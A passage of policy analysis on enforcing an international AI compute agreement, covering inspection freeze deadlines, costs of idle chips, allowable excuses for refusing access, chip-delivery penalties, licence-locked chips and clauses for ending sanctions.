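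It would help to set separate deadlines for freezing a site and for entering it. The inspected state might have one hour to pause the chips and disconnect the outside cables, then 24 hours to admit the team. In the first hour, 100,000 H100s at the assumed speed could perform about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, which is well below the limit for a new training run but slightly above the limit for further training of an old model. The operator would have to keep the power on, because switching off the chips would erase their working memory, which might hold evidence.

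A freeze would also interrupt honest customers. At the draft's price, 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion. If they last four years, each idle day wastes about $2 million of that, besides any lost business. That is a tolerable cost for a rare false alarm, but a hospital or an air-traffic system might depend on the same data centre. The rule would need a backup for essential services, which a cheat could try to exploit.

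It is harder to settle which excuses for refusing an inspection should be allowed. The MIRI draft lists none for a challenge inspection, which makes its rule simple to apply. It does let the technical body use less intrusive methods at sensitive declared sites, and it requires inspectors to protect secrets. A military commander would probably want firmer guarantees, particularly since the draft requires governments to register the location and size of their chip clusters and permits other governments to bomb those clusters in some circumstances.

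A short, closed list of excuses for refusing access might cover fire, armed attack and a specific military secret. The state would have to raise the excuse before the deadline and offer another way to answer the inspectors' question, such as power records or a visit to part of the building. This would protect some honest states, as managed access does for chemical plants. But a dishonest state could also use an excuse to stall while its chips kept running, so the freeze should continue during the dispute.

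The first penalty should be one that other governments can impose from outside. Stopping deliveries of new chips is promising, because a few companies in a few countries make most of the essential parts and old chips wear out. It is reversible and would hurt the government and its AI companies more than the general public. But it works slowly and would put much less pressure on a country that could make its own chips.

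The parties could penalise the state faster by assuming that it used the missing hours for forbidden training, much as trade officials assume unfavourable figures when an exporter hides its accounts. If a state closed a site with 10,000 chips for three days, the parties would assume that it had performed about 10²⁴ operations and broken the limit. The state would then gain nothing by hiding its records. But it would be reckless to let that assumption justify an attack under Article XII, since the chips might have been idle. The agreement could let the assumption justify only penalties that stop short of force.

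Scher and colleagues mention stronger ways to discourage withdrawal, including chips that stop working unless several countries renew the licence. Such chips could also enforce inspections, because the licence would lapse if the owner refused access. Like snapback, this would need no new vote, and it would stop the suspected activity itself. But a rival could abuse the system, and a determined state might bypass the licence control.

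Someone must also be able to end the penalty. A powerful suspect can block a penalty that requires a vote to begin. But if the penalty begins automatically and ends only by consensus, the accuser can keep it in place after the inspectors have had full access, as the United States could with the embargo on Iraq. The 1997 travel ban on Iraqi officials had a better ending clause, because the chief inspector's report could lift it without a vote.

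An AI agreement could copy that clause and give the head of the technical body a few days to report. Any member that disagreed could ask for a second inspection, but the penalty would not continue in the meantime. A government might still wipe its computers before admitting the team. To discourage that, the agreement could restore most chip deliveries when the inspectors were let in and hold back the rest until they had established what happened while they were kept out.
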